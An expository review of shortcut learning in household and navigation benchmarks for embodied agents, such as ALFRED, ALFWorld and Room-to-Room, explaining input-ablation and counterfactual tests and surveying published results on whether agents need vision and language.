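# Shortcut learning in household instruction-following benchmarks: testing whether agents need vision and language

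## What household instruction benchmarks test, and what counts as a shortcut

A household instruction-following benchmark is a set of simulated domestic tasks, each given in words. An agent (the program under test) receives a request such as "clean a bowl and put it in the cabinet", acts in a simulated room, and succeeds if the room ends up in the requested state. These benchmarks belong to embodied AI, which *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) describes as the study of systems that act intelligently on their surroundings through a real or simulated body.

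The success rate depends only on the final state of the room. Readers usually take a high rate as proof that the agent understood the request and looked at the room. Grounding requires both, because it means connecting the words of the instruction to the particular objects and places in front of the agent. But an agent might get the same score largely by habit, because tasks of one type always follow the same order and bowls are usually in cabinets.

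### One request, step by step

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned household tasks into text games, and one of its templates gives the request as "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet". According to *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026), a language model trained on these games receives at every step the task, a short history of its observations and actions (two steps, for the agents in that paper), the current observation, and the admissible-action list, which contains the commands possible at that moment. *TAPO* (Cong Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method for such agents, prints a prompt that puts these inputs into a few plain sentences, followed by an instruction to reason before acting.

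The game opens with a sentence that names the furniture in the room. The agent goes to a cabinet and reads either that it is closed or what is in it. If there is no bowl, the agent moves on. In one game that Chen and Chen trace, the bowl is in cabinet 4. When the agent gets there, the observation mentions a bowl and, at the same time, the action list gains the entry "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4". The agent takes the bowl, cleans it at a sink and puts it in a cabinet. If the agent checks cabinets 6 and 5 first, the episode takes ten of the fifty steps allowed. A command that fails gets the reply "Nothing happens".

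The new entry appears on the list exactly when the observation shows the bowl, so an agent could learn where the bowl is without reading the observation. This makes the list a side channel, which is an input that reveals the state of the room although nobody intended it to.

None of the scores depends on how the agent found the objects it used. The simulator compares the room with a formal description of the goal, so if the task is to put a clean bowl in a cabinet, any clean bowl in any cabinet counts. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), the benchmark from which ALFWorld takes its tasks, also reports partial credit, which is the share of goal conditions the agent met. "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions. An agent that slices the potato and puts a slice on the counter without heating it meets two of them, so it scores 50% on goal conditions and zero on task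 success. *ALFRED* also reports a version of each score weighted by path length, in which an agent that takes twice as many steps as the demonstration gets half the credit.

### The same chores in different formats

Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from four benchmarks, which differ in what the agent observes and how much of the task the simulator performs for it.

| Benchmark | Observation | Output | Tasks | Limit per episode |
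|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | First-person images | Single steps and turns; object commands with a pixel mask | Seven types, in seen and unseen rooms | 1,000 steps, or more than 10 failed actions |
| ALFWorld | Sentences | Text commands such as "go to", "take", "clean" | Six types; 140 games in seen rooms, 134 in unseen | 50 steps |
| EB-ALFRED (EmbodiedBench) | First-person images, text feedback | One of 171 to 298 high-level actions | 300, in six subsets | 30 steps |
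| EB-Habitat (EmbodiedBench) | First-person images, text feedback | One of 70 high-level skills | 300, in six subsets | 30 steps |
| LIBERO | Camera images, state of the robot's joints and gripper | Movements of a robot arm | 130, in four suites | 600 steps in the original experiments |

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between high-level and low-level actions. A low-level action is a small movement that a robot can make directly, such as "move forward 0.1 m" or a slight turn of the gripper. A high-level action is a command that stands for a series of low-level actions. For example, "find a HandTowel" may involve turning, scanning the room and moving towards the towel. When the simulator carries out that command, its code does the searching, and the agent only has to decide that the next step is to find a towel.

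An ALFRED agent moves one step or one turn at a time, and to pick up a bowl it must mark the bowl's pixels in its current image. The simulator handles the grasp, and Deitke and colleagues note that a Pickup command succeeds if the agent is looking at the object from close enough. Yang and colleagues classify ALFRED's actions as high-level in their comparison of benchmarks, which fits Pickup and Open but not movement. Each task comes with a one-sentence goal and step-by-step instructions. Crowd workers wrote both while watching a video of the demonstration, so the instructions include route directions such as "Walk to the coffee maker on the right."

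ALFRED has seven task types: placing one object, placing two, stacking, cleaning an object and placing it, heating an object and placing it, cooling an object and placing it, and examining an object under a lamp. Each type has a fixed order of steps, called its task structure. To clean and place a bowl, for example, the agent finds the bowl, takes it, cleans it and places it. The test tasks are divided into a seen split, set in rooms that also appear in training, and an unseen split, set in new rooms.

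ALFWorld keeps six of the seven task types, leaving out the stacking tasks, and drops the step-by-step instructions. Its standard games have only two wordings for each type, so the only other version of the bowl request is "put a clean bowl in cabinet". Its commands are high-level, so the agent doesn't have to plan a route to "go to cabinet 4" or operate the tap to "clean" something, but it still chooses which cabinet to try.

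ALFWorld usually describes the room to the agent in text. Shridhar and colleagues built a version in which an object detector turns camera images into the same sentences, but the language models that now compete on ALFWorld mostly play the text games, where they receive no images. Blanking the observation in those games removes a written description in which every object already has a name and a number. This can show whether an agent uses the description, but not whether it needs vision, because the agent never has to do the hard part of vision, which is recognising objects such as bowls.

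The list of admissible actions was added to the usual set-up later. Shridhar and colleagues first gave their agents candidate commands from the game engine, but the agents overfitted and failed completely when moved to the visual simulator, so the researchers had their agent compose commands word by word instead. The list returned with recent language models trained by reinforcement learning.

EmbodiedBench tests general-purpose models that take images and text, without training them on the tasks; by default the prompt includes ten worked examples. EB-ALFRED reuses ALFRED's chores but replaces walking with commands such as "find an apple", which work for any object. EB-Habitat uses a different simulator and lets the agent navigate only to furniture that can hold things, so an agent looking for an apple has to decide which counter or drawer to visit. In both, a text message reports whether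 the last action was valid and sometimes why it failed, for example because the agent is already holding something. Each has six subsets of fifty tasks: basic requests, requests that need common sense, requests placed within a long text, requests that describe an object by its colour or shape, requests that describe it by its position, and tasks that need long sequences of actions. Images presumably matter most for colour, shape and position. EmbodiedBench's other two environments, one for navigation and one for a robot arm, use low-level actions.

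Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created *LIBERO* to study how robots learn one task after another, and researchers have since adopted its tasks as a general test for robot-arm models. One task, which resembles the bowl request, is to open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it. The simulator stops the episode when the drawer is open and the bowl is inside. Three of the four suites have ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and only position distinguishes the correct bowl from an identical one. In LIBERO-Object, it picks up a different object in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement and changes only the goal, so at the start of an episode only the instruction identifies the task. The fourth suite, LIBERO-100, mixes all of these variations and consists of 90 short tasks (LIBERO-90) and 10 long ones (LIBERO-Long).

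### How agents learn, and how they learn shortcuts

In imitation learning, a model trains on recorded demonstrations and learns to output the demonstrator's next action. LIBERO provides fifty demonstrations per task, recorded from people steering the simulated arm. ALFRED's demonstrations come from a planning program that has complete information about the room and takes short, direct routes to each object. The program never has to search for an object, so a model trained on its demonstrations gets no examples of searching.

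In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error from a reward, typically given for completing the task. Shridhar and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld without success, because an agent that composes commands word by word almost never produces a valid one by chance. Agents that start from pretrained language models and train with reinforcement learning now complete about 90% of the games. When the reward depends only on the end state, an agent that succeeds by habit receives the same reward as one that checks its surroundings carefully.

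A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers typically start with a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so much of what a VLA does is imitate the behavior in those recordings.

Any of this training can lead to shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term for decision rules that do well on a standard benchmark but fail under harder conditions. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to guessing when the arrangement no longer held, because it had learned the positions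 rather than the shapes. Both rules fit the training images equally well, so the network could not have inferred which one people had in mind.

For household benchmarks, it is useful to define a shortcut slightly more widely, as a rule that earns a high score without the ability the benchmark's designers meant to test. This includes both rules that a network learned and rules that a programmer wrote.

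Shortcuts are harder to define in household tasks than in the example with stars and moons. Knowing that bowls tend to be in cabinets is common sense, and Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld partly in the hope that agents would learn such knowledge from text and apply it in new rooms. It seems fine for an agent to expect a bowl in the cabinet and look there first, provided it drops that expectation when the cabinet turns out to be empty. The expectation becomes a shortcut when the rooms are so regular that it is almost always right, and the score no longer depends on whether the agent checked.

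Testing an agent in unseen rooms does not establish whether it relies on shortcuts. The ALFWorld paper describes its unseen split as a test outside the training distribution, which is fair for room layouts. But the task types and goal templates are the same as in training, and Chen and Chen point out that objects also lie in similar places across the scenes. A test of whether agents rely on those usual places would put objects somewhere new, such as a bowl where bowls never appeared in training.

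### What it can mean to say that an agent did not need an input

Suppose an agent completes most of its tasks and a critic objects that it did not need the images. There are three things the critic could mean, and they call for different evidence. (The same goes for the instruction, or for any other input.)

The critic could mean that the benchmark can be solved without images, whether or not this particular agent uses them. That is a claim about the tasks, and a single example proves it. The example might be a model that was trained without images from the start and still scores well, or a scripted reference, which is a hand-written program with little or no perception. Geirhos and colleagues recommend looking for such surprisingly strong baselines, and mention a system that answered questions about a film it had never been shown. A low score from a blind agent proves much less, because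 someone may yet build a better one. The quantity of interest is the blind ceiling, the best success rate that any agent lacking the input could reach, and an actual blind agent's score gives only a lower bound on it.

The critic could also mean that this trained model ignores its images. A script can't show that, so the evidence has to come from the model itself. The most direct evidence is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing so that the correct action changes too. For example, when the agent is at cabinet 4 and about to pick up the bowl, a tester can delete the bowl from its observation. A model that relies on the observation will stop trying to pick up the bowl, while one that ignores the observation will issue the same command as before. Chen and Chen run this test on ALFWorld's text, changing the observation and the action list separately to find out which of them a model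 uses.

Blanking the whole input of a trained model is a less precise test. A sharp drop in success may mean that the model relied on the input, or that the blank disrupted it because its training included no blank inputs. If success stays about the same, the model may ignore the input, or it may normally use the input but can rely on other cues when it is missing.

Third, the critic could mean that the model uses its images but could manage without them. Someone putting away dishes in their own kitchen could probably do it in the dark, but they still look when the light is on. Showing this takes both kinds of test, because the model must respond when the input changes and still succeed when the input is removed. Chen and Chen describe an ALFWorld agent that reads both the observation and the action list, keeps most of its success when either one is useless, and loses most of it when both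 are.

A benchmark can be solved without images if a model scores well while ignoring them, or if a model that reads them does nearly as well once they are removed. But showing that a benchmark can be solved without its observations, for example by a script that solves every game, does not show that a given trained model ignores them. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score just as well. This sensible rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, but it does not show that the ability is missing. A high success rate is good evidence on its own that a model used the input only when the best possible score without that input is low.

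## How to remove an input, and what to compare the result with

The direct way to estimate a blind ceiling is to remove the input and count how often an agent still succeeds. The result depends on whether the input is removed before training or only at test time, what replaces it, which other inputs remain, and which score is used for comparison.

### Before training, or only at the test

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the retraining version in four steps. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch, and scores it on the reduced test set. For ALFRED, this would mean deleting the images from all the demonstrations, training an agent on only the instructions and actions, and running it without images in the test rooms. A high score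 would be evidence about the benchmark, since the test doesn't involve the sighted agent.

The other version takes an agent that trained with images and blanks them only at the test. This tests the agent itself and needs no retraining, but the blanks are unfamiliar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of such unfamiliarity in photo classification in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs scored 76.7% on intact ones and 0.5% on damaged ones. Networks trained on damaged photographs from the start reached 63.5% on damaged ones, so the remaining pixels still held much of the information needed, and most of the first network's drop came from the photographs' unfamiliar look. A household agent that fails when its images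 are blanked may be failing for the same reason.

Retraining avoids this problem but produces a different model, whose success does not show which inputs the original model used. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) gives a clear example from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models that read only the second sentence do well on the standard datasets. But models that read both sentences got most of a set of examples right that had been edited to make the one-sentence models fail, so they were using the first sentence.

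Removing one input at a time is also misleading when inputs are redundant. The ALFWorld agent that could work from either the observation or the action list would still work if only one were removed, so a tester should remove inputs together as well as separately.

Few testers can retrain the largest general-purpose models from scratch, so they rerun the same prompt without the images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports such a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual reasoning tasks, with the grading unchanged. The blind model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. In one task, the question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The blind model correctly answered no, citing a distance it could not see. Many of the questions have only two plausible answers, so a single blind run would mix lucky guesses with tasks that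 leak their answers, and repeating the run is a fairly easy way to separate them.

Prompting a model without images shows what it can already answer, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark. To measure what a model could learn, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a text-only model on part of the test questions and scored it on the rest, rotating the parts until every question had a score. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout and contents of rooms in videos, training raised the text-only score from 24.7% to 42.7%, and much of the text-only success came from patterns in the question templates. Training made almost no difference on MMMU, a collection of knowledge-heavy questions with images, although the older model GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without the images. Success without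 images on MMMU came mostly from general knowledge.

Household tasks can leak in both ways. A model may know from its general training that bowls tend to be in cabinets, but it would learn that the tasks follow a few templates only by training on the benchmark. It makes sense to run both tests where possible and treat the higher score as a lower bound on the blind ceiling, as Brown and colleagues do with theirs.

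### What takes the input's place, and what stays behind

Researchers usually replace an input inside a neural network with a vector of zeros, which leaves the architecture and the number of parameters unchanged. For a language model, they usually use an empty string or a prompt with no image attached. None of these is inherently neutral because, as Hooker and colleagues point out, a replacement value is uninformative only if the model learned during training to treat it that way.

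Nonsense text of the same length keeps the prompt's format intact. A mismatched input is a real instruction from another task, or images from another room. Because it resembles a normal input, unfamiliarity is less of a concern, but it points to the wrong action. An agent that follows instructions faithfully will carry out the wrong task and score close to zero, perhaps lower than an agent that gets no instruction and defaults to the most common task. Mismatching an input at test time is therefore a good way to find out whether a model relies on it, but the resulting score is a poor estimate of how well the model could do without it.

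Removals can also be incomplete. *A Persistent Spatial Semantic Representation for High-level Natural Language Instruction Execution* (2021) presents an ALFRED agent that builds a three-dimensional map from its images and chooses sub-goals one at a time. In one experiment, the researchers zeroed the agent's record of earlier sub-goals but kept the markers of their position in the sequence. Success in familiar rooms fell only from 29.6% to 29.4%. The markers still gave the agent a count of its earlier sub-goals, which is often the useful part of the record for tasks with a fixed structure.

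*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar leak in a benchmark where agents answer questions about a walk through a simulated house. Some questions ask how many rooms the route passed through. In the conditions where the model received selected images from the correct route, the number of images equalled the right answer in 69 of 116 cases, so counting them would score 59.5%. Blacking out the images without changing their number would preserve that shortcut. A tester should therefore list everything that still reaches the model after an input is removed, including counts, lengths and labels.

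### The founding example

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, brought systematic input removal to agents that move through simulated homes. Their best-known results come from Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which an agent follows a written route between fixed viewpoints in photographed homes. At each step the full model M receives the current image V, the instruction L, its previous action a, and limited information W about which movements are possible. If the agent faces a wall, for example, W rules out going forward. Thomason and colleagues replaced V, L or both with zeros and trained a separate model for each case, using the code and training procedure released by the benchmark's creators.

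| Model | Inputs | Success with teacher forcing, seen / unseen homes | Success with student forcing, seen / unseen homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | M(V, L, a; W) | 27.1% / 19.6% | 38.6% / 21.8% |
| Language and previous action | M(0, L, a; W) | 23.0% / 22.1% | 15.4% / 13.9% |
| Vision and previous action | M(V, 0, a; W) | 21.2% / 16.6% | 30.6% / 13.3% |
| Previous action only | M(0, 0, a; W) | 18.5% / 17.1% | 4.1% / 3.2% |
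| Random direction, then forward | none (a fixed rule) | 15.9% / 16.3% | 15.9% / 16.3% |

Under teacher forcing, the agent with no images beat the full model in unseen homes, 22.1% to 19.6%. Thomason and colleagues suggest that images of unfamiliar homes may have added more noise than useful information. Even the model that had only its previous action and W slightly outscored the fixed rule. It could do so because the demonstrated routes are regular. They rarely turn left straight after turning right, and they contain a fairly typical number of forward steps.

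The order reversed when the training changed from teacher forcing to student forcing. In teacher forcing, the agent takes the correct action at every training step, whatever it predicted, so it sees only the views along the correct route. In student forcing, it takes the actions it predicts, wanders off the route, and learns at each point which action would lead back towards the goal. With student forcing, the full model reached 21.8% in unseen homes and the language-only model fell to 13.9%. Thomason and colleagues think the wider exploration helped the full model connect the views with the instructions.

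With student forcing, an agent given only its previous action scored 3.2%, down from 17.1%, but this drop does not show that the benchmark requires vision and language. The tasks had not changed, only how well each model learned. An agent without images had already solved 22.1% of the tasks, and the best sighted agent in the comparison did no better. An unlucky choice of training method can therefore make a benchmark look much more demanding than it is. Anyone reporting a blind score should try several training methods and report the best result, even if the full model works best with another.

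Results on question answering also show why the choice of comparison matters. In Embodied Question Answering (EQA), an agent finds an object in a simulated house and answers a question about it. Thomason and colleagues supplied the last five images of the correct route to test only the answering. The full model answered 64.0% correctly, far above the 19.8% from always giving the most common answer but much closer to the 48.8% from a model given only the question. A model given the images but no question got 44.2%. The question alone helps because some answers are predictable. About half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" are grey, for instance, although the benchmark's creators had tried to filter out predictable questions. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) independently found that simple question-only models beat or nearly matched the existing methods.

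IQUAD V1, another set of questions about simulated rooms, was much harder to answer from a single input. It uses randomly generated room arrangements so that the same question has different answers in different rooms. A model given only the question scored 41.7%, exactly the chance level. A model given the locations of all the objects but no question scored 43.5% in unseen rooms, and the full model scored 88.3%. The full model's score is good evidence that it combined the two inputs, because neither of the models with only one input came close.

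The comparison matters as much for recent models. Garg and colleagues had a small open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, walk towards a target object and then answer multiple-choice questions about the correct route. It reached the target in none of 200 episodes and moved about a metre on average, but it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, well above the 33% expected by chance. It scored 45.4% with no images. With images from the correct route, it scored 57.4%, so the route held useful evidence that the agent had failed to collect.

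Garg and colleagues also break the scores down by question type, and the two agents differ widely within these types despite their near tie overall. On questions about whether something had disappeared from view, the walking agent scored 61.8% and the blind one 36.3%. On questions about whether an object was there, the walking agent did worse, with 40.7% against 57.5%. Because gains on one type of task can cancel losses on another in the overall score, a removal test on a household benchmark should report each task type separately.

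### When the full model also fails

Shridhar and colleagues knew of these results and ran the same test when they published ALFRED. They trained one agent without the instruction and another without images, and compared them with full models. Their best full model also had to estimate its own progress through the task, which helped it slightly.

| Agent | Task success, seen / unseen rooms | Goal conditions met, seen / unseen rooms |
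|---|---|---|
| No language | 0.2% / 0.2% | 5.0% / 6.6% |
| No vision | 0.0% / 0.2% | 3.9% / 6.6% |
| Basic full model | 2.1% / 0.5% | 7.4% / 7.1% |
| Full model with progress estimates | 4.0% / 0.4% | 9.4% / 7.0% |
| People | not tested / 91.0% | not tested / 94.5% |

They concluded that both vision and language are necessary to accomplish the tasks. The figures for unseen rooms cannot support that conclusion. There were 1,529 test instructions in those rooms, so 0.4% is about six successes and 0.2% is about three. This is a floor effect. The full model almost always fails, so removing an input can hardly lower its success rate. Partial credit does not reveal a difference either, because all four agents met about 7% of the goal conditions.

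The results in seen rooms are somewhat better evidence, because the best full model succeeded about 60 times and the agents that lacked an input succeeded a handful of times at most. This suggests that the best full model used both vision and language. But it solved only 4% of the tasks, so its results are little evidence of how the other 96% could be solved, and they can't show that every possible agent would need both inputs.

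One remedy is to score smaller pieces of the task. Shridhar and colleagues moved the agent along the demonstration to the start of a sub-goal, such as heating an object, and let it continue from there. In seen rooms, the agent without language averaged 59% on these sub-goals, against 68% for the best full model, after an adjustment for path length. It was as good as the full model at heating and cooling, where an agent already holding a potato at a microwave hardly needs instructions, but much worse at walking to the right place (28% against 51%). Without vision, agents scored below 2% on every sub-goal. Part of their difficulty was having to mark an object's pixels in an image they could not see, so this result does not isolate the need to recognise objects or search for them.

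Later agents were good enough to make removal informative on whole tasks. The map-building agent of 2021, which *A Persistent Spatial Semantic Representation for High-level Natural Language Instruction Execution* describes, completed 29.6% of validation tasks in seen rooms and 18.3% in unseen ones. Without its language input it completed 0.9% and 0.2%. It had only the one-sentence goal to go on, so without that sentence it had no way to know which task to attempt. (ALFRED-L, a later set of tests with altered instructions, examines how closely agents follow the wording.)

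The researchers also stopped the agent from using its visual map to choose the next sub-goal, but left the map available for finding the object. Success was 30.0% and 18.9%, within the variation between repeated runs. The agent could often choose a sub-goal without the map, but it still used the map to decide where to carry it out. ALFRED's original removals could not have revealed this difference, because success was too rare. A tester should first check that the full model succeeds often enough for a loss to be visible, and switch to sub-goals or easier tasks if it doesn't.

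### When the ablated agent is a poor learner

In the original ALFWorld paper, Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent that acted with no visual or textual feedback. After 50,000 training episodes across all the task types, it completed 0.0% of the tasks in the visual simulator, in both seen and unseen rooms. Their main agent, which read text descriptions of what the camera detected, completed 18.8% in seen rooms and 10.1% in unseen rooms. They took the first agent's failure as evidence that agents cannot succeed by memorising sequences of actions.

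The zero shows only that this agent did not learn to do so. It had to compose its commands word by word, and without feedback it could not tell whether a command had failed. The main agent, with all its inputs, failed more than four times in five, so the set-up was difficult for any learner. Also, a memorised list of commands cannot allow for a bowl that moves from one cabinet to another, but a memorised routine that tries each cabinet in turn can, with very little feedback.

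The same paper describes such a routine. To produce training examples, Shridhar and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert that splits each task into a fixed series of sub-goals. For heating, it finds the object, picks it up, finds the microwave, heats the object, finds the destination and puts the object there. They describe such experts as relatively straightforward to design for ALFWorld. The expert is not blind, because it reacts to the state of the game. Still, its existence should have raised doubts about whether a neural network's failure could show that routines don't work, and a script did later solve the games with almost no observation. When an ablated network scores zero, it is worth spending an afternoon on a hand-written program before concluding anything about the benchmark.

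Even better learners miss some shortcuts when an input is removed, because those shortcuts depend on a small part of each input. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by planting code words in a dataset of sentence pairs. Code word A in the first sentence and B in the second meant that the second sentence followed from the first. A with F meant a contradiction, and A with D meant neither. No single code word reveals the label, so a model that reads one sentence does no better than chance, while a model that reads both can score perfectly without understanding either.

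They found a milder version in real data. A model that read only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although that noun looks useless to a human reader. A household equivalent would be an agent that recognises a familiar kitchen from a single frame, reads the word "bowl", and goes to where the bowls always are in that kitchen. It would fail if either the images or the instruction were removed, even though it never checks where the bowl is.

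### When the removed input does several jobs

*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt Room-to-Room as VLN-CE, in which an agent moves forward 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time and can get stuck on furniture. Routes take about 56 actions, compared with four to six jumps between viewpoints in the original. A hand-written agent that picks a random direction and walks forward succeeds in about 3% of unseen episodes, while a similar agent succeeded in 16.3% in the original benchmark. Part of that 16.3% came from the network of viewpoints, which guarantees that every move takes the agent to another viewpoint.

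VLN-CE agents receive colour images and depth images, which record the distance to each surface. Krantz and colleagues retrained a simple model with different inputs removed. In unseen homes, the full model succeeded in 20% of episodes. The success rate was 17% without colour images, 17% without the instruction, 4% without depth images, and 0% without either kind of image. Choosing actions at random succeeded in 3% of episodes.

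The results of removing colour, depth and the route description separately suggest that most of this model's success came from moving competently along the sort of path that routes usually take. Colour, which an agent would need to pick out most of the landmarks in a description, added only three points, and so did the description itself. Krantz and colleagues think that depth helps an agent learn early on to move without colliding, and that without this skill it hardly gets far enough to learn to follow instructions. Removing all vision at once would cut success from 20% to nothing, which could be mistaken for evidence that the agent had been matching the words of the route to what it saw.

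The same caution applies to household agents, which use their cameras both to avoid the table and to find the bowl. A tester can separate these uses by keeping depth while removing colour, or by letting the simulator control movement and removing vision only from the choice of object. Testers also need to repeat the removals as agents improve. Krantz and colleagues raised success in unseen homes to 32% with a better architecture and more elaborate training, but they ran their removals only on the simple model. That model's 17% success without instructions therefore does not show how much the stronger agent relied on language.

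## Testing whether the instruction is needed

*ALFRED-L* (Akula, Gella and colleagues, 2022) tested how much of ALFRED's text an agent needs, using agents much stronger than the original ones. One test deleted the words for direction and position from both the goal sentence and the step-by-step instructions, so an instruction to move to the right-hand end of the desk became "Move desk". The other deleted all the step-by-step instructions and kept the goal sentence.

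| Agent | All text, seen / unseen rooms | No spatial words | No step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic Transformer (ET) | 31.5% / 2.7% | 20.3% / 1.6% | 31.1% / 2.5% |
| ET without language pretraining | 26.2% / 2.1% | 17.9% / 1.2% | 25.8% / 2.0% |
| ET+Synth (extra synthetic training data) | 44.7% / 6.5% | 35.2% / 4.1% | 44.1% / 6.2% |
| HiTuT (predicts sub-goals, can backtrack) | 25.2% / 12.4% | 17.6% / 8.6% | 24.1% / 11.5% |
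| MOCA (chooses actions and objects separately) | 19.1% / 3.7% | 15.2% / 2.9% | 18.7% / 3.7% |

Removing the spatial words reduced these agents' success rates in seen rooms by 20% to 35% in relative terms. The largest relative drop, 43%, was in unseen rooms, where success fell only from 2.1% to 1.2%, or by about seven tasks out of 821. Removing all the step-by-step instructions reduced success by less than 7%, according to the researchers' figures. Without images, success fell to zero, though an ALFRED agent also needs images to mark the objects it has to pick up.

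Deleting some of the words did more damage than deleting whole instructions, probably because Akula and colleagues deleted the spatial words only at test time but retrained the agents from scratch without the step-by-step instructions. In *LACMA*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also deleted the step-by-step instructions and kept the goal, but only at test time. Their copy of ET fell from 34.7% to 22.0% in seen rooms and from 3.5% to 0.8% in unseen ones. So an ET agent trained with the instructions relies on them to some extent, or is at least disrupted by their absence, while an ET agent trained without them does about as well as one that has them.

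Yang and colleagues trained their own agent, also called LACMA, to match its internal state at each moment to the current instruction. It completed 36.9% of tasks in seen rooms with the full text, barely more than ET, and none without the step-by-step instructions. The two agents' success rates on the normal benchmark would not have shown this difference in how much they rely on those instructions.

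### The goal sentence was still there

Akula and colleagues concluded that the agents make poor use of language and exploit shallow visual patterns instead. But the agents still had the goal sentence, which specifies what to move and where to put it. The retraining results show that the step-by-step instructions are largely redundant once an agent has the goal, at least for the tasks it can already do. The map-building agent of 2021 worked from the goal sentence alone and could do almost nothing without it. By contrast, Shridhar and colleagues found that the goal sentence added little for ALFRED's original, much weaker agent, which did about as well with the step-by-step instructions alone as with both texts.

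This redundancy is unsurprising in seen rooms, where an agent that remembers the kitchen can find the knife without directions. Unseen rooms should be harder, since the goal sentence usually doesn't give the knife's location. Akula and colleagues suggest that agents may succeed there with only the goal because objects are in predictable places. Without the directions, HiTuT, the best agent in unseen rooms, completed only about seven fewer of the 821 tasks. But it failed nearly nine tasks in ten either way, and the directions might have helped a better agent with some of those.

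An agent can also need to know which task it has without needing to understand a sentence. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated two-armed robot does long household tasks. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry of 2025, which received no text instruction, only a learned vector for each of the 50 tasks, in effect a task number. The researchers considered this safe because the same 50 tasks appeared in training and evaluation. The entry scored 26%, counting partial credit.

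The team kept the design when the challenge grew to 100 tasks. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report that a single model with task vectors scored 39% on average, again with partial credit. Neither entry came with a matching version that read the text, so reading might have helped. Still, an agent that could not read won the competition, so a high rank in it was not evidence that an agent understood instructions.

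### Adding a step to the instructions

An agent that understands its instructions should cope when someone removes or adds a step. Akula and colleagues built a new test split, also called ALFRED-L, from ALFRED's validation tasks. One part, NAV-ONLY, omits every instruction to handle an object, so the agent only has to walk the route. REV-1 keeps the original task and adds a step at the end that sends the agent back, and REV-n adds several such steps. In one REV-1 example, the agent cleans a knife, puts it on a plate, and then walks back to the sink. The wording was familiar, since "back" occurs almost 10,000 times in ALFRED's instructions.

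In seen rooms, ET+Synth fell from 44.7% on the original tasks to 9.2% on REV-1 and 7.8% on REV-n. HiTuT fell from 25.2% to 2.4% and 1.8%, and MOCA from 19.1% to 0.5% and zero. The scoring accepts a final position within 1.25 metres of the correct one. Akula and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to tasks where the original end point was already that close, so these successes probably don't involve any walking back. When they tightened the limit to 0.5 metres, every agent scored zero.

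The collapse is strong evidence that these agents depend on ALFRED's task structure. Every training task ends with handling an object, so an agent can learn to stop after the last placement without reading its instructions to the end. But the collapse does not show that the agents ignored the earlier instructions. They might have used the text to choose the right object but never learned to continue past the point where every demonstration stopped. Training agents on a few tasks with extra steps, then testing them on different extra steps, would help distinguish these explanations.

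Success rose on NAV-ONLY, reaching 51.3% for ET+Synth. This is weak evidence that the agents noticed the change, because the score depends only on the final position. An agent that ignored the missing steps and followed its usual route could still pass.

More recent planners do respond to changes in wording, but they can do worse even when the meaning stays the same. *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shortened 1,303 ALFRED instructions while trying to preserve their meaning, for example from "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". All three annotators had to agree that the two versions of each instruction asked for the same thing. Across six agents built on general-purpose models, success fell by 8 points on average, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 49.1% to 39.5%.

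An agent that ignored its instruction would have lost nothing here. But some of the shortened versions left out useful information, such as that a cup was in the fridge, so part of the loss would be expected even from an agent that reads carefully. GPT-4o also returned empty plans 8.6 percentage points more often, so much of its loss may come from failing to produce a plan rather than from planning the wrong task.

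### Following the current step

In *Are you doing what I say?*, Chiang, Yeh and colleagues (2021) looked inside ALFRED agents for signs that they follow the instructions one at a time. ALFRED's demonstrations record which instruction each action belongs to. For each action, Chiang and colleagues found the word that got the most attention from the agent (attention is the weight a neural network puts on each part of its input) and identified the instruction containing that word. Their boundary adherence score is the share of actions for which this instruction matched the recorded one.

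In seen rooms, ALFRED's original agent scored 0.59 and MOCA scored 0.45, compared with 0.29 for attention spread at random. In unseen rooms, the original agent dropped to 0.35, barely above the random score of 0.33, while MOCA stayed at 0.44. So both agents had learned some connection between the text and their progress, but what the original agent had learned hardly carried over to unseen rooms.

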